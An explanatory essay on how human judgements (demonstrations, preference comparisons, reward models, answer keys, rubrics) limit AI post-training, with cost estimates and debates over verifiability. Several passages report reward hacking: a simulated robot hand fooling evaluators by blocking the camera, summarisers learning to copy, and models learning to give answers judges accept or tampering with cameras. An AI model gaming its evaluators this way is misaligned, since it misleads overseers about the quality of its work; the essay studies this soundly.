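# Human feedback and labelling as a limit on which AI capabilities can be trained

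## How human judgement enters the training of a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers build one in two phases. First they produce a base model by adjusting the program's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. All later training is called post-training, and it uses people's judgements. These include example answers, choices between two answers, marks and corrections, as well as the answer keys and marking schemes that determine whether an attempt counts as a success. Such judgements cost money, many need a person who knows the subject, and some are wrong. How far this limits which abilities developers can train into AI systems is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal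 on where in the process the judgements are used.

### Prediction and imitation

Text prediction needs no human grader, because the next word of an existing text is the correct answer. The resulting system continues text but is not yet a system that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert also known as the RLHF Book, gives an example. Asked to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and fragments of calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, stopped after giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

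Both models had learned the fact. The RLHF Book accordingly treats post-training largely as elicitation, drawing out abilities the base model already has. Lambert does not think this makes post-training superficial, and points to base models that score higher on whole suites of reasoning tests after reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems.

Post-training usually begins with people writing demonstrations, which are example answers to a range of prompts. The model is trained to imitate them, using the same next-word objective as in pretraining. Writing demonstrations is laborious because the writer has to be able to do the task. Demonstrations also contain no information about which answers to avoid.

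### Turning choices into scores

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, so developers also collect preference comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten.

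Reinforcement learning, though, needs a number for each output. To get one, developers take a language model, replace its final layer so that it emits a single score instead of a next word, and adjust it until its scores fit the choices people made. This is the reward model. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

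P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

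Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more.

The preferred answer in a pair is not necessarily right, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences shift with context and framing, and that on complex matters they can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three choices.

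With a reward model in hand, the developer can dispense with people for a while. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the language model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual version the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

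where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model now gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that it gave after imitation alone. The second term is a fine for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its size. Developers impose it because the reward model is only a fitted guess at what people would choose. Press too hard on the score and the model may find outputs that score well without doing what the task intends, a failure known as reward hacking.

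### The quantities in 2017 and 2022

In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and his co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, not language models, on goals that nobody had written down as a formula. One goal was a backflip. While a simulated robot called Hopper moved about, at first at random, the software picked pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a person chose the one closer to a backflip. These choices updated the reward model while the robot kept practising against it. After 900 comparisons the robot flipped, landed upright and flipped again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took less than an hour of human effort and about 70 hours of simulated practice. Writing a scoring formula by hand took two hours and produced an uglier flip.

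The researchers were the evaluators in that case. For other tasks they hired contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues also compared the costs of labour and computing. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Since the two costs were already similar, further savings on labels would have had little benefit.

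In these experiments, results were poor when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The researchers had trained the reward model only on early behaviour. Lambert reports the same concern for current language models, saying that preference data works best when it comes from the model in training or a closely related one. A stock of old comparisons therefore loses some of its value as the model changes, which affects how many judgements a developer needs.

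Training language models took more labels than training robots. In 2019 OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-2 model, using 5,000 human labels to train it to continue text in a given style and 60,000 to train it to summarize.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, set the standard recipe for training language models with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI and selected with a screening test. The work had three stages.

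| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | about 13,000 | a written answer to each |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | a ranking of four to nine model answers to each |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | no labels |

Ranking several answers at once gave more comparisons per sitting. Four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the 33,000 rankings contained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less the ties. Contractors ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 answers to train the reward model, which then scored the 256,000 answers that each InstructGPT model produced in the last stage. Because the two numbers are comparable, the reward model saved labour only through reuse, by scoring answers for models of three sizes.

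The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, whose choices never entered the training data, agreed on 77.3%. Chance agreement on a two-way choice would be 50%, so the contractors clearly shared a standard, though they still disagreed often. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. This was enough to change the product so that, on OpenAI's test prompts, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

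### Judging once, in advance

The methods described so far require people to look at outputs, or at least a sample of them. People can instead make their judgements before any outputs exist, by writing down the correct answer to a problem or a set of tests that a working program must pass. Software can then score any number of attempts, and such a score is called a verifiable reward. Current practice differs from InstructGPT mainly in that it relies much more on verifiable rewards. The RLHF Book lists imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the three methods of modern post-training. Meanwhile, developers have come to rely less on demonstrations. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a newsletter post from around the time of Llama 3.1, already described demand for human-written answers as shrinking among the leading developers,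 except for new and difficult kinds of task.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them about the newer work. The start-ups sell tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a grader, which assigns the score. One task might give the model a code repository with a bug in it, and the grader runs the tests. Another asks for a summary table in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, whereas a comparison in the 2017 Atari experiments cost less than a cent of labour. However, the model may attempt each task a great many times. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails or every attempt passes, the scores don't distinguish better strategies from worse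 ones, and the model learns nothing.

Many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer key. For these, developers write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached, and have a language model check each answer against them. *Autorubric* (2026) shows how many verdicts a limited amount of expert work can support. It used rubrics with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts, and four fifths of the prompts went into training. Over 50 training steps, with 32 prompts a step and eight answers to each prompt, the judging model gave roughly 95,000 verdicts on some 12,800 answers, at a cost of about $12. The average rubric score in training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the prompts and then fell back.

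People can judge in advance only if they can state what success looks like. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between two kinds of reward. Reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need people's choices, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. Rubrics cover more tasks than answer keys do, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend strongly on the quality of whatever applies them. Recent training runs mix all of these.

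### Price, availability and validity

The claim that human judgement limits AI training can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim that human feedback limits training can be about price, meaning that people could provide the judgements but these would cost more than the improvement is worth. Christiano and colleagues called it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person score everything a program does when it needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Ouyang and colleagues used the same words about supervising a model on every task it performs, and most of their comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor "for cost reasons". Reward models and rubrics both reduce the cost by using each human judgement for more training.

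The claim may instead be that too few people are qualified, whatever the fee. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip items that called for expertise they lacked, and none of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves had a doctorate. This method collects the least data on the hardest subjects. Lambert describes data vendors as short of supply, with mathematics and coding work having to be booked weeks ahead. But experts themselves may not be what is scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding them "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is hard.

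Even when judges are available and paid, their feedback can lack validity because they cannot tell good work from bad, or because they reward something other than what the developer wanted. In 2017 a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators approved. Thousands more comparisons from the same people at the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick. OpenAI reported that it helped to draw thick white lines in the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. In the 2019 work on summaries, the labellers' instructions asked only for accuracy. The labellers favoured sentences copied whole from the source, and the model learned to copy. Writing the judgement down in advance does not prevent such errors. If an answer key contains a mistake, the program that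 applies it will mark every correct attempt at that problem as wrong.

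## Theoretical arguments that judgement limits what can be trained

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) bases a general claim about AI training on the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Filling in a Sudoku takes many trial placements, but anyone can check a finished grid in moments. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do, and some take longer to check. A writer can write an essay faster than a fact-checker can confirm every statement in it. Similarly, anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

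Wei, an AI researcher, concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He calls this verifier's law. A task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good;
- speed: a grader can check a solution within seconds;
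- scale: the grader can check many solutions at the same time;
- low noise: the verdicts track the real quality of solutions closely;
- continuous reward: the grader can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The reasoning behind the list is that training consists of many small adjustments, each of which needs a score. A grader with these properties allows more adjustments in a given time and makes each more informative. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and searches for better ones. One problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Software can check whether an arrangement fits and rank those that do by the size of the outer hexagon.

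Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as answer keys and tests. Sometimes this helps only partly. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers would be enough to check most answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but the checker would still have to look up an obscure name.

Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, describes an answer key as privileged information, which the grader has and the model lacks. Without the key, Kim argues, checking the final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it. What the law implies therefore depends on whether checking requires a key. AlphaEvolve can work on a problem that nobody has solved, because the problem itself provides a way to test solutions. Training with answer keys uses problems that somebody has already solved, and it is useful only if the model can then solve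 new ones. In domains that depend on answer keys, human judgement still sets a limit, because someone has to produce correct keys for problems similar enough to the ones that matter.

Wei describes ease of training as proportional to verifiability, but he gives no unit for either and no way to combine the five properties. The law therefore cannot be used to rank a task with quick but noisy checks against one with slow but exact checks. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few tasks that could have counted against the law. A better test would compare progress across domains that differ in how easily people can check the work.

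Limiting the law to solvable tasks also risks making it circular, because a defender can say that any easily checked task AI fails at is unsolvable. One example is guessing a 128-bit encryption key. A correct key exists, and software can test a guess in a fraction of a second, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. Nobody expects AI to find keys by practising. The five properties account for this case better than the slogan does, because the task lacks the last one. Wei also predicts that, in the next few years, AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. People can test this prediction on problems already known to have a solution.

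The law is best read as a claim about what reinforcement learning can add, because base models learn a great deal from predicting text without anyone grading their outputs. Even if the law is right, AI may still be able to learn tasks that are hard to check.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed a shorter list. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy treats verifiability as how far an AI can "practice" something. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the beginning; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each one. Resettability is not on Wei's list, and it rules out tasks such as negotiating with real customers, who remember the last attempt. But Karpathy's conditions don't require the score to be right, so a reward model fitted to careless ratings would meet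 all three while failing Wei's requirement of low noise.

### How much one judgement can teach

Information theory puts a number on the effect of noise. Its unit is the bit, the amount that someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A pass-or-fail verdict, or a choice between two outputs, can therefore carry at most one bit. If half the answers are good and the judge errs with probability p, equally often in both directions, the verdict carries

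1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p), the binary entropy, is the uncertainty that the judge's unreliability leaves behind.

| Judge's error rate | Bits per judgement | Judgements needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The information in a judge's verdicts falls much faster than the judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 60% of the time does better than chance, but a developer needs about 25 of that judge's verdicts to learn as much as from one verdict by a judge who is right 95% of the time. The InstructGPT contractors, who agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, fall between these two judges. If each contractor departed from a common standard at random and independently, this agreement implies an error rate of about 16%, which gives about 0.36 bits of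 information per comparison.

These figures assume that half the answers are good. On a hard task the model nearly always fails, so each verdict provides little information. If the model succeeds once in 64 attempts, even a perfect judge's verdicts provide only 0.12 bits each on average, and if it never succeeds, they provide none. Judging errors also do more damage on hard tasks. At the same success rate, a judge with a 5% error rate will pass about 1.5% of all attempts correctly and about 4.9% by mistake, so roughly three quarters of the rewarded answers will be wrong.

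A ranking carries more information than a single choice, though less than its number of pairs suggests. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but most of the pairwise results follow from the others. There are only 362,880 possible orders, or 18.5 bits of information. Even if each of InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings had covered nine answers without ties or mistakes, together they would have contained about 76 kilobytes.

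A demonstration carries much more information than a verdict because it supplies a target for every word. If the model had given the next word a probability of one quarter, seeing that word supplies two bits. At an average of two bits a word, a 200-word answer supplies 400 bits, while a verdict on the same answer supplies at most one. Many of those 400 bits concern the writer's phrasing and have little to do with whether the answer is right. The advantage of a verdict is that it applies to the model's own output, including mistakes that no writer of demonstrations would have thought of.

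### Random error, shared bias and taste

The table treats every error as independent, and collecting more labels can reduce the effect of independent errors. If each judge independently errs on a fifth of answers, a majority vote of three judges errs on 10.4%, a vote of five on 5.8% and a vote of eleven on 1.2%. Developers can get this benefit without collecting several votes on each answer, because a reward model fitted to many answers, each judged once, averages over similar cases, and its scores come to reflect what the judges usually prefer.

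When all the judges make the same mistake, averaging their judgements does not correct it. If a tenth of the answers contain a flaw that no judge notices, the judges will approve those answers whether there are eleven of them or eleven thousand. Agreement between judges does not reveal the mistake, because judges who all miss the same flaw still agree with each other. The InstructGPT agreement rates, and the 16% derived from them, are therefore evidence only about random error.

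Reinforcement learning can make a shared bias worse. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are right, 40% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but convincing. If judges accept the right answers and the convincing ones, a sixth of what they accept is wrong. Training on their verdicts will remove the plainly wrong answers but will not discourage the convincing ones. If these are easier to produce than right answers, their share may grow well beyond a sixth. Researchers have measured this effect by over-optimising reward models. Giving the evaluators a better view helped with the robot hand in 2017.

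Judges can also disagree without anybody being wrong. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where X is the prompt and Y the answer wanted. H(Y) is the uncertainty about that answer before anyone reads the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. No model of any size can exceed R*, because it has only the prompt to go on. Majumdar divides the shortfall in two. The resolvable part comes from facts that exist but are missing from the prompt, and the subjective part from questions that have no settled answer.

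For example, if half the readers of a story want plain prose and half want ornate prose, and the prompt doesn't mention style, R* for the choice of style is zero. Adding a sentence about the reader's taste raises it to one. If the reader has no settled taste, no added sentence will help. Majumdar classifies formal proofs and fully specified programs as having no shortfall, factual questions and medical diagnosis as having a shortfall that more context can close, and creative writing and open-ended advice as having a permanent one.

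This ceiling is less restrictive than it may seem, because it also applies to a human author given the same prompt, and it concerns matching one particular answer, when a reader may be happy with many different stories. Majumdar allows for this by letting a task treat many outputs as equivalent, such as programs that pass the same tests. In his comparison of published benchmarks, the best scores on most writing tests had levelled off well below full marks, while the mathematics scores that had levelled off were nearly perfect. That fits the theory, but unreliable grading of the writing tests would produce the same pattern.

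### Whether checking is easier than doing

How much developers should worry about shared mistakes depends on how well people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. Those who are optimistic about this often cite complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and most mathematicians believe, though nobody has proved, that no computer can quickly solve some of these problems. This supports the optimists less than they suppose, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

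Outside that class, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments, doesn't think this example matters much for handing work to an AI, because someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so. He appeals to ordinary experience, in which people review papers more easily than they write them and recognise useful software that they couldn't have built.

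The reply to Christiano is that reviewers look competent because nobody requires them to catch everything. Rejecting work that looks doubtful also doesn't protect against flawed work that looks sound. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure, because the author can keep to methods he understands, while the checker has to assess whatever methods the author used. A layperson can see that the pages and photographs on a website like Instagram load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. Wei nevertheless uses such a website as an example of something any layperson can quickly verify works properly.

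A second model may be able to help judges find hidden flaws. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 experiments, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are poor at finding bugs in a large body of code but much better at confirming one that a model has pointed out. Kim explains that such a critique can be useful because it saves the judge the work of finding the flaw, even though someone with unlimited computing power could have worked out everything in it from the code. However, confirming individual bugs doesn't show that none are left.

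John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), expects people who delegate difficult research to AI to miss defects in the work, as buyers do with products. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he gives the examples of his own keyboard, carpet, refrigerator and flip-flops. He believes that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find defects that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know to look for these defects, manufacturers have no incentive to fix them.

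In the discussion of the post, Wentworth extends the argument to cases where even hindsight doesn't help. In his example, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which then fails. The worker who made a backup connector can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. Similarly, a customer who outsources code could in principle check it with formal verification, which proves by computer that a program meets a precise specification, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the program.

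Other participants weren't persuaded. One said that when he learned more about popular products, he mostly found merits he hadn't noticed. He added that a buyer with little time can still choose well, even if unlimited research would turn up improvements. Another argued that a choice of refrigerator is hard to check because nobody can define "the best refrigerator for me", and that complexity theory doesn't apply to problems without a definition. The belief about household goods also rests on Wentworth's impressions, and a reply to a request for evidence called it "very testable" but very costly to test.

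Training can discourage a defect even if judges sometimes miss it, as long as they notice it often enough. Suppose honest work wins approval 70% of the time and an unnoticed shortcut wins it 80% of the time. If judges notice the shortcut in one case in five and always reject it when they do, its approval rate falls to 64%, and training will discourage it. If they notice it in only one case in twenty, the rate is 76%, and training will reinforce it. The break-even point is one case in eight. Christiano's everyday examples show that people often catch a useful share of faults, which is enough for many purposes. Wentworth's argument is strongest for defects that hardly anyone looks for, which are the shared biases that extra labels can't remove.

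### Goals that are hard to measure

Christiano, the optimist in the dispute over checking, also worries about judgement. Part one of *What failure looks like* (2019), "You get what you measure", compares two aims. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't use trial and error, because no result comes soon enough to show which attempts helped. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction with life and helping them live well.

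The first aim in each pair is already easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, since it can search a huge number of strategies for ones that raise the measured quantity. He thinks people will correct the measures for a while, but that the corrections will eventually become too complicated for unaided human reasoning.

A common objection is that people notice when an optimiser has solved the wrong problem. This is less reassuring when an error looks reasonable or a system acts without waiting for approval. George Dantzig, who invented a widely used method of mathematical optimisation in the 1940s, did notice the errors when he used it to plan his own diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he stopped counting vinegar as a food, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for a common-sense diet. But these errors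 were ridiculous, and he was free to ignore the recommendations.

Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman discussed a case of this kind in the comments on *What failure looks like*. Christiano thought developers could prevent crude harms by training systems to take actions whose results people would rate as acceptable on video, but that the videos would still look fine once things had gone wrong in ways humans couldn't understand. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had earlier warned that such a system might do best by tampering with the camera. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering would leave early signs, which a weaker AI could recognise and score low, though he expected this protection to fail eventually. Shulman was more hopeful about the slow kind of failure because he thought people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI and to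 undo damage such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks.

Philosophy may be the hardest subject to judge. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, starts *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) from the premise that a good long-term future depends on answering many difficult philosophical questions correctly. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he describes philosophy as a slow but general way of solving problems that people can use in situations unlike any they have met. One of his examples is the question of whether insects or reinforcement-learning programs deserve moral concern.

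Philosophy does badly on each of Wei's five properties. Philosophers don't agree on which answers are good, nobody can check an answer within seconds, and few people are qualified to try. Even experts can't be sure that their feedback is right. If training depends on feedback, AI systems will improve faster at work with clear results. Dai discusses in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* whether their wisdom must lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

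Some critics reply that philosophical arguments that merely look good are one case of a general problem with training on human approval, and that a general solution would cover them. Others would wait for well-behaved AI assistants to help with the questions, though people would then have to judge the assistants' philosophy. Feedback on philosophy is scarce, but some is available, because readers who can't tell whether a theory of ethics is true can still spot a contradiction or an invalid step in the argument for it.

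### Generalising beyond what people can judge

The main objection to all these arguments is that a model may generalise beyond its labels. People would judge the cases they can, and the model would infer what makes an answer good and apply the same standard to cases people can't judge.

Lambert describes base models that scored higher on whole suites of reasoning tests after training on some mathematics problems, so they did not extrapolate at random. This makes Dai's claim in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, that machine-learning systems extrapolate "in an essentially random way" when they meet unfamiliar inputs, hard to defend for language models. It is harder to say whether a model extrapolates in the direction that its developers want.

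Suppose that people grade only easy problems and make no mistakes. A model could earn every reward by following either the rule "give the correct answer" or the rule "give the answer that the judges would accept". The two rules lead to different answers only on hard problems, where the judges can be fooled, so more labels on easy problems wouldn't show which rule the model has learned. Which one it learns depends on which is easier for it to learn, given its earlier training.

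The base model already has much of the relevant knowledge and skill, so labels may only have to select it. Picking one of a thousand existing ways of answering takes about ten bits, which 36 independent judgements could supply even at an error rate of 20%. If post-training mostly elicits what the model already has, a shortage of labels is a minor obstacle. But base models learn from text written by people, mistakes included, so they are also well prepared to predict what people will accept.

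When judges make the same mistakes even on easy problems, the rule "give the answer judges will accept" fits the labels better than the rule "give the correct answer", and training will favour it. A developer who hopes the model will generalise therefore has reason to prefer a small set of easy cases with reliable labels over a larger set of hard cases on which judges make the same mistakes.

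## Spending records and interviews: what judgements cost in different domains

Developers rarely publish how much they pay for human judgements or how that compares with their other costs, and none of these arguments settles either question. Most of the evidence comes from labelling companies' revenues, job advertisements and interviews, and much of it comes from people who have something to sell.

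### Labels and computing

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They divided the total estimated revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, by the reported computing costs of six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. They counted only each model's final training run, which produces the released version.

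Both halves of this ratio are rough. The revenues cover work for any customer and purpose, including experiments and unreleased models, while the computing costs cover only six runs, which pushes the ratio up. The revenues also leave out labelling by developers' own staff, which pushes it down. Even a single company's revenue is uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for Scale in 2024, whereas *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts it above $1.4 billion.

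Zhu and Kang also write that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The factor of 88 is presumably an average of the companies' growth rates, in which a very small company can outweigh a large one. It can't be the growth in total costs, because Zhu and Kang attribute most of it to Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million, and an extra $99 million isn't enough to multiply a total that includes Scale by 88. Zhu and Kang don't expect such growth to continue.

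Zhu and Kang support their main estimate with two cases. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train its reasoning model MiniMax-M1, using about 140,000 items for reinforcement learning. MiniMax didn't publish what the items cost, so Zhu and Kang assumed $100 each, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the cost of computing. They valued the 600 annotations for SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, at about the same price each, for a total of $60,000 against $360 of computing. They point out that even if the assumed price is ten times too high, the labels cost about 3 times as much as the computing in the first case and 17 times as much in the second.

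The result for MiniMax depends almost entirely on that price. At $3.57 an item, the labels would cost as much as the computing, and many training items cost less than that because nobody writes them specifically for training. Kourabi and Patel describe a project, SWE-rebench, that made coding tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and revise their work. Software went through 450,000 proposed changes and kept 21,336 in which at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. The programmers had already written the tests for their own projects. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

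Zhu and Kang say that the $100 applies to items labelled by people, not to answers copied from another model. MiniMax may well have used copied answers. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The $14 million is therefore an estimate of what MiniMax's data would cost if people produced it, not a record of what MiniMax paid.

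Barber and Denain interviewed nine people by call and nine in writing in early 2026, and formed nearly the opposite impression. They compare a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated software and tasks in which models practise, with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. The first sum is about 5% of the second. They conclude that spending on computing will still far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

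Most of the disagreement comes from whether the authors divide labelling costs by the cost of final training runs or by the cost of all research computing. Research computing includes final runs, small-scale experiments, the generation of artificial data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. If final runs are 9.6% of research computing, labels that cost 3.1 times as much as the final runs cost about 30% as much as all research computing.

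| What is compared | Ratio of labels to computing |
|---|---|
| Labelling companies' revenues and six final runs, 2024 | 3.1 |
| The same revenues and all research computing, at OpenAI's proportions | 0.3 |
| MiniMax-M1's items at $100 each and the computing to train it | 28 |
| The same items and MiniMax's research computing over a year ($141 million) | 0.1 |
| Anthropic's discussed spending on environments and OpenAI's projected research computing, 2026 | 0.05 |

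The change of divisor removes a factor of about ten from the gap between 3.1 and 0.05, leaving a factor of about six. Some of that remains because environments are only one kind of data that developers buy, and some because the comparison is between one company's purchases and a larger company's computers. OpenAI's research computing also nearly quadrupled between 2024 and the 2026 projection. However, a budget for environments pays for more than judgement. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites at about $20,000 each, and that money goes mostly to programmers.

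It is fairer to divide by spending on research computing, because the labelling companies' revenues also include sales of labels for research. But we can't tell from either ratio whether labels limit what developers can train. An input that takes 5% of a budget can still hold up the work if nobody can supply more of it, and developers may spend half their budget on something because it is worth buying in quantity.

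### Why experts write graders

The price of a judgement also depends on how often a developer can use it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks whose answers no program can score, and the model attempts each one 64 times in a training run. An expert marks each attempt in 15 minutes and earns $111 an hour. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish newspaper Dagens PS, gives this as the average rate on Mercor's page for experts.

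10,000 × 64 × ¼ hour = 160,000 hours

160,000 hours × $111 = $17.8 million

This is a year's full-time work for about 80 people, and it would have to be repeated for the next training run. If the developer instead buys tasks with automatic graders at $1,000 each, a price in the middle of the range that Barber and Denain heard, it pays $10 million and can reuse the graders in later runs. Marking by hand would cost $89 million over five runs.

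On a single run, hand marking would be cheaper if an expert needed less than about eight and a half minutes per attempt. But the $17.8 million covers only the experts' pay, while the $1,000 is the price to the customer. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to contractors. If their share is two thirds, a customer would pay about $27 million for one pass of marking. Training a reward model on a sample of the marks would reduce the labour but add the model's own errors.

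Reusing a grader multiplies its mistakes as well as its benefits. Over five runs, the same grader scores each task 320 times, so if it has a loophole, the model has 320 chances to find it.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that this makes cheap tasks a false economy. They expected a typical attempt to reach 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) within a year. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts at a task would cost $480, and doing this five times would cost $2,400. A developer who bought a $100 task to save money would then spend 24 times as much on computing, and might learn very little from it. In their experience, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, so five rounds of 64 attempts cost $480. They therefore thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500 per task.

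Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it gains if developers accept the argument. The calculation also uses the retail price of the model Grok 4, on the reasoning that a developer gives up sales when it uses its computers for training. That overstates the cost if the computers would otherwise have stood idle. A bad task does waste computing, but that doesn't mean spending on tasks should rise in proportion to spending on computing, since a $300 task may be good enough. They predicted that task prices would reach a few thousand dollars within about a year. About six months later, most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were still $2,000 or less, with $20,000 "rare but possible" for complicated software work.

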